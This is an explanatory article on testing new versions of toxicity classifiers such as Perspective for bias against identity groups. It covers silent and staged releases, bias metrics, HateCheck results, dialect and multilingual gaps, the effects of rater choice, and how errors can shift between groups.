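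### Running both versions on live comments

A frozen test set can't contain this week's arguments or slang, so before release a platform can run the new version alongside the old one. Both versions score every incoming comment, but the platform acts only on the old version's scores. This gives the platform a paired comparison on current traffic without exposing users to faults in the new version.

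A silent run cannot test the new version on comments that the old version has discouraged people from writing. Someone whose posts the old version kept flagging may already avoid the word "gay" or have left the site. If the old version warns authors before they post, the platform should score their first drafts as well as the comments they publish.

Labels make a silent run much more informative, and the platform can begin with the comments on which the versions disagree, since the others don't affect the paired test. Suppose 100,000 comments mention a group, and the two versions give different decisions on 3,000 of them. Only the old version flags 2,000 of these, and only the new version flags the other 1,000. Raters judge 300 random comments of each kind and find that 60% of the old version's extra flags and 70% of the new version's are on harmless comments. Scaled up, the results are:

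| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old version flags | 1,200 false positives fixed | 800 new misses |
| Only the new version flags | 700 new false positives | 300 comments newly caught |

The new version makes about 500 fewer false positives, give or take 120, and misses about 500 more toxic comments. Without labels, the platform would know only that the new version flags 1,000 fewer comments. To estimate each version's error rates, the platform would need these 600 labels plus labels for a random sample of the other 97,000 comments. Comments on which the versions disagree may need more raters than usual, since Gomez and colleagues found that classifiers disagreed more on texts that divided human annotators.

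The next step is a staged release, in which the new version makes decisions for a small random share of users and then for a larger one. This can reveal effects that a silent run cannot, such as people rewriting their comments or leaving. Assigning whole accounts or communities to a version works better than assigning single comments, which could give the same person inconsistent decisions within one conversation. The comparison is no longer paired, so it needs more labels. Detecting a fall from 12% to 9% would take about 3,200 harmless comments, 1,600 under each version, compared with about 600 in the paired test.

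Appeals can supplement those labels. If moderators uphold fewer appeals from people who write about a group after the new version is introduced, it is probably restricting fewer harmless comments about that group. Comparing appeal rates between groups is less reliable, since some people are more likely to appeal than others, and many never learn that the platform has reduced the visibility of their posts. Appeals against removals can't be used to detect missed abuse, so the platform also needs user reports and random samples.

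TensorFlow recommends checking fairness throughout development and after launch, "not the day before launch". A platform that follows this advice will have most of the contents of a release report before it has to decide:

| Part of the report | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Test set | Source, dates, method of selection and labeling |
| Thresholds | The matched threshold for each version, plus results at the old threshold |
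| Errors by group | False positive and false negative rates for both versions, with the number of comments |
| Changed decisions | Errors fixed and introduced, and the net change with its 95% interval |
| Groups and terms | Every group tested, terms kept out of the fix, and the correction for multiple tests |
| Training | Number of runs, the range of results, and a control with random extra data |
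| Live checks | Labels for disagreements, and results of the staged release |

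## What comparisons of Perspective's versions found

Google researchers compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its fifth in 2018 and with its sixth in 2019. They published no error rates at any threshold and no counts of changed decisions, so their results fall well short of the release report outlined above. But websites could use these models, and the 2019 tests covered real comments as well as template sentences.

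The first model, TOXICITY@1, drew the complaints of 2017. In a 2018 post, *Unintended bias and names of frequently targeted groups*, Jigsaw described how it had tried to correct the fault. According to Borkan and colleagues' summary, Jigsaw used the balancing method from the Wikipedia experiment, and most of the data it added was short comments. The live models were also trained on comments from the New York Times. The papers on these models do not give the amount of added data or list the words it covered.

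### The 2018 model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every model with a "model card", a one- or two-page document on what the model is for, how they tested it and how well it works for different groups. One of their two example cards was for Perspective, with charts for the first version and the fifth, then the latest. Vasserman co-wrote the paper, so this was partly Jigsaw's own evaluation.

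Mitchell and colleagues ran Perspective's first and fifth versions on a variant of the template set that covered combinations of identities, and calculated pinned AUC for each group. The first version had low values for several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". The fifth version's values were more equal, which they attribute to Jigsaw's mitigation. They also suggest that teams like Jigsaw's might find such faults earlier if model cards were a standard part of launches. That is plausible here, because "gay" would have stood out in the first test with templates.

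The card is much less useful for estimating what the change meant for a website. It gives no false positive rates, although the paper's other example card, for a model that detects smiles, gives false positive and false negative rates at a threshold of 0.5 with 95% intervals. A site that acted on scores above 0.8 could not work out from the Perspective card how many fewer harmless comments the fifth version would flag. Mitchell and colleagues also warn in the card that the template sentences cover "only a small set of very specific comments".

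Pinned AUC also made the original fault look milder than it was. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* reports that, on template sentences, pinned AUC rose between TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6 from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual", from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian". A value of 0.85 suggests a mediocre classifier, but TOXICITY@1's scores for harmless sentences with "homosexual" were far worse than that.

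The reason is that half of the template sentences for each term are toxic, so pinned AUC is the average of four AUCs, one for each kind of pair. For "homosexual" in TOXICITY@1, Borkan and colleagues report three of them: a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.00 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. For pinned AUC to be 0.85, the fourth, for the whole test set, must have been about 0.99. The three high values therefore masked the low BPSN AUC. Averaging also means that an improvement in BPSN AUC alone raises pinned AUC by only a quarter as much.

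Jigsaw's researchers also showed that pinned AUC can change when the model does not. They deleted a random half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for TOXICITY@1 and from 0.96 to 0.97 for TOXICITY@6, so the apparent benefit of the mitigation for "gay" shrank from 0.09 to 0.06.

### Template sentences in the first and sixth versions

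Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with separate metrics and published results for the 20 of 50 terms on which the models did worst. The table shows 11 of those 20. A low BPSN AUC indicates a risk of false positives. A positive AEG means that harmless sentences with the term tend to score higher than other harmless sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@6 | AEG, non-toxic, TOXICITY@1 | AEG, non-toxic, TOXICITY@6 |
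|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| trans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| african american | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
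| lgbtq | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.03 |

TOXICITY@1 scored a toxic sentence about another group above a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" only 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random scores. In TOXICITY@6, this percentage, called BPSN AUC, rose to 91%. "Gay" improved less and ended with the lowest BPSN AUC of the 20 terms, with about one in six pairs still in the wrong order. BNSP AUC, which would fall if toxic sentences about a group scored too low, did not fall for any of the 20 terms.

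### What the average equality gap adds

The AEG for "gay" barely moved, from 0.48 to 0.47, which means that harmless sentences containing "gay" outscored other harmless sentences in 98% of pairs before and 97% after. BPSN AUC could rise so much at the same time because the AEG depends only on which sentence scores higher, not on the size of the difference.

Suppose harmless background sentences score about 0.1 and toxic ones about 0.8. If the harmless "gay" sentences fall from 0.9 to 0.5, they still outscore every other harmless sentence, so the AEG stays at 0.5. But they now score below the toxic sentences, so BPSN AUC rises from 0 to 1, and a site with a threshold of 0.7 stops flagging them. The change between the two versions was probably similar but less complete. The bias against "gay" got smaller, but a site that used TOXICITY@6 to rank comments for its moderators would still have ranked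 harmless sentences with the word as more suspicious than nearly all other harmless sentences.

For some other terms, the AEG rose. Harmless sentences with "queer" scored higher than other harmless sentences in 78% of pairs under TOXICITY@1 and 88% under TOXICITY@6. The share rose from 85% to 91% for "bisexual" and from 45% to 66% for "african american".

The figures don't support that conclusion, partly because of how the AEG works. The template set has the same number of sentences for every term, and each term's background consists of the sentences with the other terms. Apart from ties, the 50 AEGs for harmless sentences must therefore average zero, however good the classifier is. When sentences with "trans" and "heterosexual" fall in the ranking, others must rise even if their scores don't change. Since Borkan and colleagues do not report the scores, it is unclear whether "african american"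 sentences scored higher in TOXICITY@6 or the sentences around them scored lower.

A higher AEG also does not necessarily produce any false positives. For "african american", BPSN AUC was 1.00 in both versions, so practically every toxic background sentence still scored higher than every harmless sentence with the term. For "bisexual", BPSN AUC improved while AEG got worse. A platform would see more false positives only if the scores of harmless sentences with the term really rose and some of them crossed its threshold.

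"Queer" is the only term in the table for which both metrics got worse. Its BPSN AUC fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.98, which could come from chance differences in training, since each version is a single trained model and the paper gives no intervals. Still, "queer" was one of the most skewed words in the Wikipedia data, so the balancing method should have helped it.

### Real comments

Borkan and colleagues also scored the human-labeled Civil Comments with both versions. They looked separately at comments of fewer than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data, and showed results for every identity group with more than 100 short comments.

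On short comments, TOXICITY@6 did better than TOXICITY@1 for most groups and on most metrics. In TOXICITY@1, the scores of harmless short comments that mention gay or lesbian people overlapped almost entirely with those of toxic ones, so the scores were almost no help in telling the two apart. In TOXICITY@6, the harmless comments tended to score lower, which the researchers call "some improvement".

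Scores for comments about Black people and Asian people did not improve. Borkan and colleagues point out that Jigsaw had added no harmless training text for these groups. This omission was serious for Black people, because real comments about them were among those most biased toward high scores, along with comments about gay or lesbian people and Jewish people. Comments about Asian people were among the least affected.

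The two checks that Jigsaw's researchers had developed in the Wikipedia experiment would have raised little concern about "black". In Dixon and colleagues' training data, the word was only slightly more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, so their balancing rule would have required adding only about 130 passages, a small fraction of what "gay" needed. The word's many uses unrelated to people may have hidden a larger imbalance. On template sentences, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 even in TOXICITY@1, and only its AEG of 0.26 suggested a problem.

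Even if Perspective scored comments that mention Black people more fairly, Black authors might not benefit much. Fortune (2019) reported on a study that found Perspective often classified comments in African American vernacular as toxic. Such comments may contain no identity term, so balancing the training data by term could easily fail to correct their scores.

Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Borkan and colleagues suggest the mitigation may not have carried over to longer comments. But TOXICITY@1 had also been less biased on those comments, so there was less bias to correct. It is unclear from the results which explanation matters more. A news site whose readers write long comments could expect a smaller reduction in bias from the new version than a site with many one-line replies.

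Vasserman summarized the tests in much the same way in slides from 2019, reporting "real improvement" on template sentences but only "mixed results" on real comments, with bias remaining in short comments. Platform staff who had read only the previous year's model card would probably have expected more improvement.

### How much of the change came from the added data

Since AUC and AEG depend only on the order of the scores, Jigsaw could not have produced these results just by lowering every score.

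The best evidence that the added data helped is that results improved most on short comments, which had received most of the new text. Results did not improve on comments about Black and Asian people, which had received none. Jigsaw may have added data where the bias was worst, in which case the groups that received it also had the most room for improvement. That could explain the result for Asian people but not for Black people, where there was plenty of room for improvement and a generally better model should have helped too.

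The control in the Wikipedia experiment supports the same conclusion, and *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* describes the models in that experiment as similar to TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6.

However, the gains do not match the amount of text each word would have needed. If the Wikipedia data are a fair guide, the balancing rule required only about 80 added passages for "lesbian", about a fortieth as many as for "gay". Yet "lesbian" reached a BPSN AUC of 0.98 and "gay" only 0.84. Perhaps the passages about gay people also lowered the scores of similarly used words, or perhaps "gay" was harder to correct because it is a common insult. Another change between the versions could also have contributed.

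Four numbered versions came between TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6, so there was time for other changes. Jigsaw may have added ordinary training comments, corrected labels or altered the model's design, but the two 2019 papers mention only the bias mitigation. Google was also collecting new material. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google reclaiming identity labels to improve machine learning abuse filters*, it set up stalls at Pride events in Sydney, Auckland and San Francisco in 2018 and invited people to write down, anonymously, how they describe themselves and the people they love. These statements resemble the sentences that Perspective got wrong much more than encyclopedia text does. The papers on TOXICITY@6 do not mention them, so Jigsaw may not have used them for that version.

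Jigsaw could have answered the question by retraining the sixth version without the added examples, ideally several times. Neither paper reports such a test, and outsiders could not run it because the training data are private.

Another weakness of the template results is that the same researchers chose the words for both the fix and the test. The added text was ordinary prose, so the models were not trained on the test sentences, but they were trained on new harmless examples of some of the same words. A large gain for "lesbian" is therefore weak evidence of improvement for words that Jigsaw never listed.

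The human-labeled comments are a better test in this respect because their identity groups do not depend on a list of words. The improvement was smaller on these comments, as expected if the fix worked mainly for the listed words. But real comments are also harder to classify and less reliably labeled, so the overlap is probably not the only reason.

The added data probably caused most of the improvement for "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" on templates, and a good part of the improvement on short comments about gay and lesbian people. It is much less certain that the added data caused the smaller gains on other terms. Results for "heterosexual", for example, improved even though the term had no excess of toxic comments in the Wikipedia data.

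### The multilingual model of 2021

On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw launched a new kind of model that handles many languages at once. That month, Vasserman told VentureBeat that the large language models Jigsaw now used "have reduced bias", but the article contains no figures to support this.

Lees and colleagues published bias results for the new model a few months later. They had again used data augmentation to reduce bias, and tested the model on templates in 12 languages. Most combinations of group and language scored above 0.7 on the three AUC metrics, which the researchers call strong. But 0.7 is a lenient threshold for BPSN AUC, since TOXICITY@1, the model that had caused the complaints, fell below it for only three terms on the 2019 English templates. The two sets of templates differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model could meet this standard and still show noticeable bias for many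 groups.

The Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" scored even lower, with a BPSN AUC of 0.5 or less, about as bad as the English word in 2017. Lees and colleagues interpret this as a sign of false positives and write that the model needs further debiasing. Jigsaw launched the model with this fault even though it had known about the same fault in English for more than four years.

These tests do not show whether the new model was less biased than the old ones, because Lees and colleagues did not include an earlier version of Perspective in the bias test. They instead compared the new model with mT5-small, a multilingual language model that they had trained on the same toxicity data, and found that their model did better for more combinations of group and language. They also seem to have tested a smaller model than the one Jigsaw launched, with 102 million parameters instead of 268 million.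 The larger model ranked toxic and harmless comments somewhat better on average across languages, but it was not necessarily less biased.

In a second test, the smaller model was trained further on Civil Comments. It then classified 94.2% of these comments correctly overall and 82.6% in the group on which it did worst. For mT5-small the figures were 94.0% and 81.8%. Accuracy counts false positives and missed abuse together, so the 82.6% doesn't show which kind of error was more common. It also doesn't measure the model that Perspective's clients used, which didn't have this extra training.

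At launch, the new model served ten languages that Perspective had not supported before, while English and the six other existing languages stayed on their old models. Developers could request the new model's English scores through a separate experimental setting, and Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages over later. According to Lees and colleagues, some earlier candidates for the new languages had failed because they did badly on bias evaluations, so Jigsaw considered bias before launch. The paper does not give those candidates' bias scores.

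Outside researchers soon tested the updated service. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote a set of deliberately difficult sentences and compared Perspective's results with those of GPT-3, prompted to do the same task. This comparison can help a platform choose between the two systems, but measuring whether Perspective had become less biased since TOXICITY@6 would require scoring the same comments with both TOXICITY@6 and the updated version.

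## Checking whether the errors moved elsewhere

A new version of a classifier can flag fewer harmless comments about gay people and still make as many mistakes as the old one if it now misses more abuse of gay people or wrongly flags more comments about a group that nobody tested. Errors can also persist in comments that quote a slur, use a dialect or are in another language, which are rare in a test set built around English identity terms. Missed abuse, other groups and each of these types of comment therefore need their own tests.

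### Missed abuse

The simplest check is to report each group's false negative rate next to its false positive rate. The result depends heavily on the kind of abuse in the test set.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The table compares the results on two of its test sets, each half toxic and half harmless. One comes from Civil Comments and the other from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection whose hateful statements mostly avoid slurs and swear words.

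| Service | False positive rate, Civil Comments | False negative rate, Civil Comments | False positive rate, ToxiGen | False negative rate, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The table leaves out OpenAI's service because its published error rates on ToxiGen don't fit its published accuracy.

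A platform that compared classifiers only by their false positives on ToxiGen would choose Perspective, which missed three quarters of the hateful statements. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements above harmless ones, but most hateful statements scored too low to count as toxic. Its AUC on Civil Comments was 0.97, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reports for its own test data. Jigsaw's figures are therefore accurate for comments like those in its test data, but they would overstate Perspective's performance on hate without swear words.

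Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of ToxiGen and found some of its labels doubtful. But Perspective also missed 55% of the offensive posts in a collection written by people, so its misses aren't confined to machine-generated text.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found a similar result by comparing Perspective's scores with ratings from a broad pool of people. Of the comments that Perspective scored high but people found harmless, 82% were classed as profanity. Among the comments that Perspective scored low but people found toxic, identity attacks were the largest category, at 39%.

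A platform can also compare errors by the identity of the person who receives a comment, even if the comment doesn't mention that identity. Nakka (2025) tested Perspective on a million tweets sent to American state legislators in January 2021 in *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender*. Perspective predicted toxicity better in tweets sent to men than in tweets sent to women, and the differences by race were mixed. Better prediction could mean fewer misses, fewer false positives or both, so a platform that repeats this test should report the two rates separately.

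### HateCheck

Most test sets mix many kinds of comment, which makes it hard to tell what a classifier gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test set that separates them. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at organisations that work on online hate, and wrote 3,728 short English test cases. These cover 18 ways of expressing hate and 11 kinds of harmless text that resemble it. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants".

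The researchers made most of the cases from templates, which they filled in with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that case and the others from the same template.

In December 2020, HateCheck tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is separate from its toxicity score, at a threshold of 0.5. On the templates, its accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group. Accuracy varied widely by kind of text, however, and a platform that compared only the groups would have missed this.

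| Kind of text | Correct label | Share Perspective got right |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statements about a group | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Neutral statements that mention a group | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Positive statements about a group | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Replies that quote hate to denounce it | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8% |

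A threshold above 0.5, which many sites use, would have reduced the false positives. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing one of the tests shows that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, not that it will do well on real comments.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song tested four language models on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, which most platforms would consider very good. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases let through.

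They then looked only at the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each template and group, they calculated

Excess error = error on the group's sentence − average error on the same sentence about the other six groups

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose a model misses a hateful sentence about women and the same sentence about immigrants, but catches it for the other five groups. The excess error for women on that template is their error minus the average for the other six groups, which is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Averaging over all hateful templates gives the group's excess false negative rate. Only the identity term changes within a template, so the difference can't come from one group having harder sentences.

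| Model | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) | Excess misses for immigrants, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, and its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike of an individual. It classified the same sentence about trans people as hateful, with an explanation that mentioned aversion to a group. Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught a matching sentence about another group in 30 templates, and the explanations differed in this way in 22 of them. Explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its answer, but moderators who see them may well be persuaded by them.

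To try to reduce the bias, Wang and Song gave the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, and ran the templates again. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points with Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 with DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition may have helped a little, but it did not eliminate the excess.

Adding the definition also raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that the definition didn't list them. The definition doesn't name immigrants, but it does list national origin, and HateCheck counts immigrants under that category, so a human moderator might have read it differently. A platform that added the definition to protect women and then tested only sentences about women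 would have seen a small improvement but not the additional misses for immigrants.

Most gaps in false positives, including GLM's for Black people, came from reclaimed slurs and shrank or disappeared when the sentences matched. GLM's remaining excess is barely statistically significant, and chance alone could produce such a result among 28 combinations of model and group.

The experiment used artificial English sentences and models from Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how much abuse of women a given platform misses. A similar gap appeared in one of the older classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested, which got 35% of the template cases about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups.

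### Groups and topics outside the list

HateCheck has no group for Jewish, Asian or Latino people, so a perfect result on it doesn't show how a classifier treats them. Other test sets have different gaps. Dixon and colleagues' template sentences include "deaf", but Hartmann and colleagues found none with the words they used for disability, such as "disabled", so they could not use the sentences to test that group.

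A platform should therefore test some groups that the fix did not cover, and look for errors in both directions. Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of majority and minority groups in otherwise identical sentences. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores in every service they tested, but terms for Latino people usually produced lower scores than "white" did. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of abuse aimed at Latino and Asian people, which would also explain why the services missed more of that abuse. Adding harmless examples about these groups, which worked for "gay", would probably make the services miss even more.

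Swapping identity words doesn't reveal all of a classifier's bias. ToxiGen contains 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless ones. The service also had very high false positive rates on statements about Muslims, yet swapping "Muslim" and "Christian" had no large effect on its scores. Other words in those statements may have triggered the flags. A platform needs to check overall error rates as well as the effect of swapping words.

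Some false positives depend on a comment's topic rather than on any group it mentions. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* asked each language model to imagine who had written short, harmless comments and in what situation. The imagined scenes were more likely to involve politics, debate or conspiracy theories when the model had wrongly flagged the comment than when it had judged it correctly. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false positives than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its false positives were more strongly associated with particular topics. Putting a topic cue in front of a comment also changed the false positive rate, so the association is not just a product of the imagined scenes. A platform can check for this kind of shift by sorting each version's false positives by topic and seeing whether any topic's share has grown.

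### Reclaimed slurs and counterspeech

Counterspeech is a reply that opposes hate, often by quoting it. Counterspeech and reclaimed slurs can both contain the words of an attack, so a classifier that no longer flags comments for the word "gay" may still flag both.

HateCheck's results for reclaimed slurs also vary from word to word. Perspective flagged all 51 harmless sentences that used one of three slurs (one racial, two anti-gay), but did much better on "queer". An average over all reclaimed slurs would hide this difference, so platforms should report results for each word separately.

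Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of each service's false positives and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. Harmless uses of slurs accounted for 23%, compared with 5% to 16% for the others. Another 9% of Perspective's were counterspeech. We would expect this pattern if Jigsaw's work had removed many errors on plain mentions but few on slurs. But these are shares of each service's errors, not error rates, and we can't tell what changed without the same analysis of TOXICITY@1. The researchers also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful.

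Newer models handle counterspeech much better. Wang and Song report that MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of HateCheck's 173 replies that quote hate, so it got 84% right, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020. MiniMax's errors were spread evenly over the groups, so a comparison between groups would show no bias, even though people who receive abuse are probably the most likely to quote it.

A platform can also test whole accounts. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes of tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. Drag queens often trade friendly insults, which Dias Oliva and colleagues describe as a way of coping with hostility. These tweets may contain no identity terms, in which case templates and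 keyword searches would miss the errors. A platform could instead invite people from the community to share their posts and say which ones were friendly.

### Dialect

The same applies to African American English. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. The human raters were part of the cause, since they were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets, and all five flagged African American English at substantially higher rates than Standard American English.

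Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect hate while discouraging it from relying on features of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on that dialect and had little effect on overall performance. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested toxicity and sentiment tools that were already in use. The test covered YouTube comments, tweets and transcribed interviews, and most of the tools still showed the bias.

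A platform tests for this by comparing false positive rates on harmless posts in African American English and in other English. Sorting posts by dialect is difficult. The program that Zhou and colleagues used to estimate dialect, which is based on 60 million tweets with location data, finds posts with strong markers of African American English. It misses posts by Black authors who write in another style, so the result applies to a way of writing rather than to Black authors as a group.

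The platform should also measure how much abuse written in the dialect the classifier misses. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a classifier less sensitive to a dialect also leaves the dialect's speakers less protected from abuse written in it.

### Other languages

A fix made with English comments may do nothing for other languages. German is the best documented case. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English, and the typical difference across all thresholds was more than fourfold.

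Machine translation might have softened the swearing, which would make the English versions less toxic. Nogara and colleagues therefore also translated Italian tweets into German and English, with similar results. They then scored summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are rarely toxic in any language, and the German ones again scored higher than the English ones. A few exact scores made up more than 10% of the German results, which they take as a sign of a fault inside the model. They found no particular words or characters that caused it. Outsiders could not trace the fault further because Jigsaw has not disclosed enough about its data and annotation. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same problem for Perspective's biases generally in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*.

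In a language less familiar to the classifier, the errors may be missed toxic text rather than false positives. A classifier that recognises almost nothing in a language will flag almost nothing, so its false positive rate will be close to zero. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent guardrail models, in eleven languages. They found that the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated when they counted only false positives.

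The systems separated harmful from harmless text less well than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but every system stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The gap between the best and worst served languages therefore grew as the systems improved. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a vendor in this field, though the paper evaluates no commercial service.

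A platform that operates in several languages can use *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents of the English cases. To test reclaimed slurs, a platform would have to collect its own examples with native speakers.

### Errors shared by the labels

Like Twitter's keyword search, all these tests treat human labels as correct, so they cannot detect a mistake that the raters and the classifier share. Having similar raters label more comments doesn't help, because they tend to make the same mistake.

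Who the raters are can change how accurate a classifier appears. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. Both correlations are weak, but a platform that recruited mainly from the first group would have found Perspective more accurate. In 2019 a Jigsaw spokesperson did not tell Fortune where the people who labeled Perspective's training data came from.

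Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, measured how much the choice of raters could matter, using 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted removal 39% of the time, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more often than white respondents.

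They then simulated moderation. In each run, they drew a team of 20 respondents, let one randomly chosen team member decide on each comment that the team had rated, and calculated how much the removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

A team that matched the American population did not equalise the results. Black users had the lowest reduction of any racial group with all four realistic teams, at 10.6% to 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users had a reduction of 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users, and caught up only when they made up about 40% of the team. When a majority of five moderators decided, as in many labeling projects, that share had to reach roughly 70%, because a small group's view rarely wins a majority vote.

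The measure counts toxicity removed but ignores harmless comments removed, so a team that deleted everything would get a perfect result. The study therefore shows whose complaints the labels reflect, but not which labels are right.

Checking where several models contradict the same label can reveal some doubtful labels. In Wang and Song's test, all four models contradicted HateCheck's label on 26 cases, when about three would be expected if their errors were independent. Of the 26 cases, 24 were attacks on individuals or on targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels non-hateful because it doesn't attack a protected group. A toxicity classifier would be correct to flag that sentence. But this check can't find mistakes that raters and models share, because the models then agree with the labels.

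A platform can instead have raters from the affected group label the same comments as its usual raters, and report results for each set of labels. It should look at the classifier's scores as well as its decisions. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that some models predicted the labels of minority raters accurately but with low confidence. A small change in the threshold could turn many of those correct decisions into errors.

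### Telling an improvement from a transfer

Suppose a platform has labeled 1,000 comments that mention gay people and 1,000 that mention women. In each set, 700 comments are harmless and 300 are toxic. The platform wants fewer false positives on comments that mention gay people, and it tests three possible replacements for its old classifier.

| | Old version | Version A | Version B | Version C |
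|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, gay people | 84 (12%) | 49 (7%) | 49 (7%) | 49 (7%) |
| Missed abuse, gay people | 45 (15%) | 42 (14%) | 45 (15%) | 75 (25%) |
| False positives, women | 42 (6%) | 40 (6%) | 77 (11%) | 42 (6%) |
| Missed abuse, women | 60 (20%) | 58 (19%) | 60 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| All errors | 231 | 189 | 231 | 226 |

The first row is the same for all three candidates, so a report that gave only the false positive rate for gay people would make them look equally successful. Version A is the only clear improvement. Version B makes 35 fewer false positives for gay people but 35 more for women. Version C makes 35 fewer false positives for gay people but misses 30 more abusive comments about them. This is exactly what happened to the identity group in the worked example when the platform raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. Version C still makes slightly fewer errors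 in total than the old version, so the total can also mislead.

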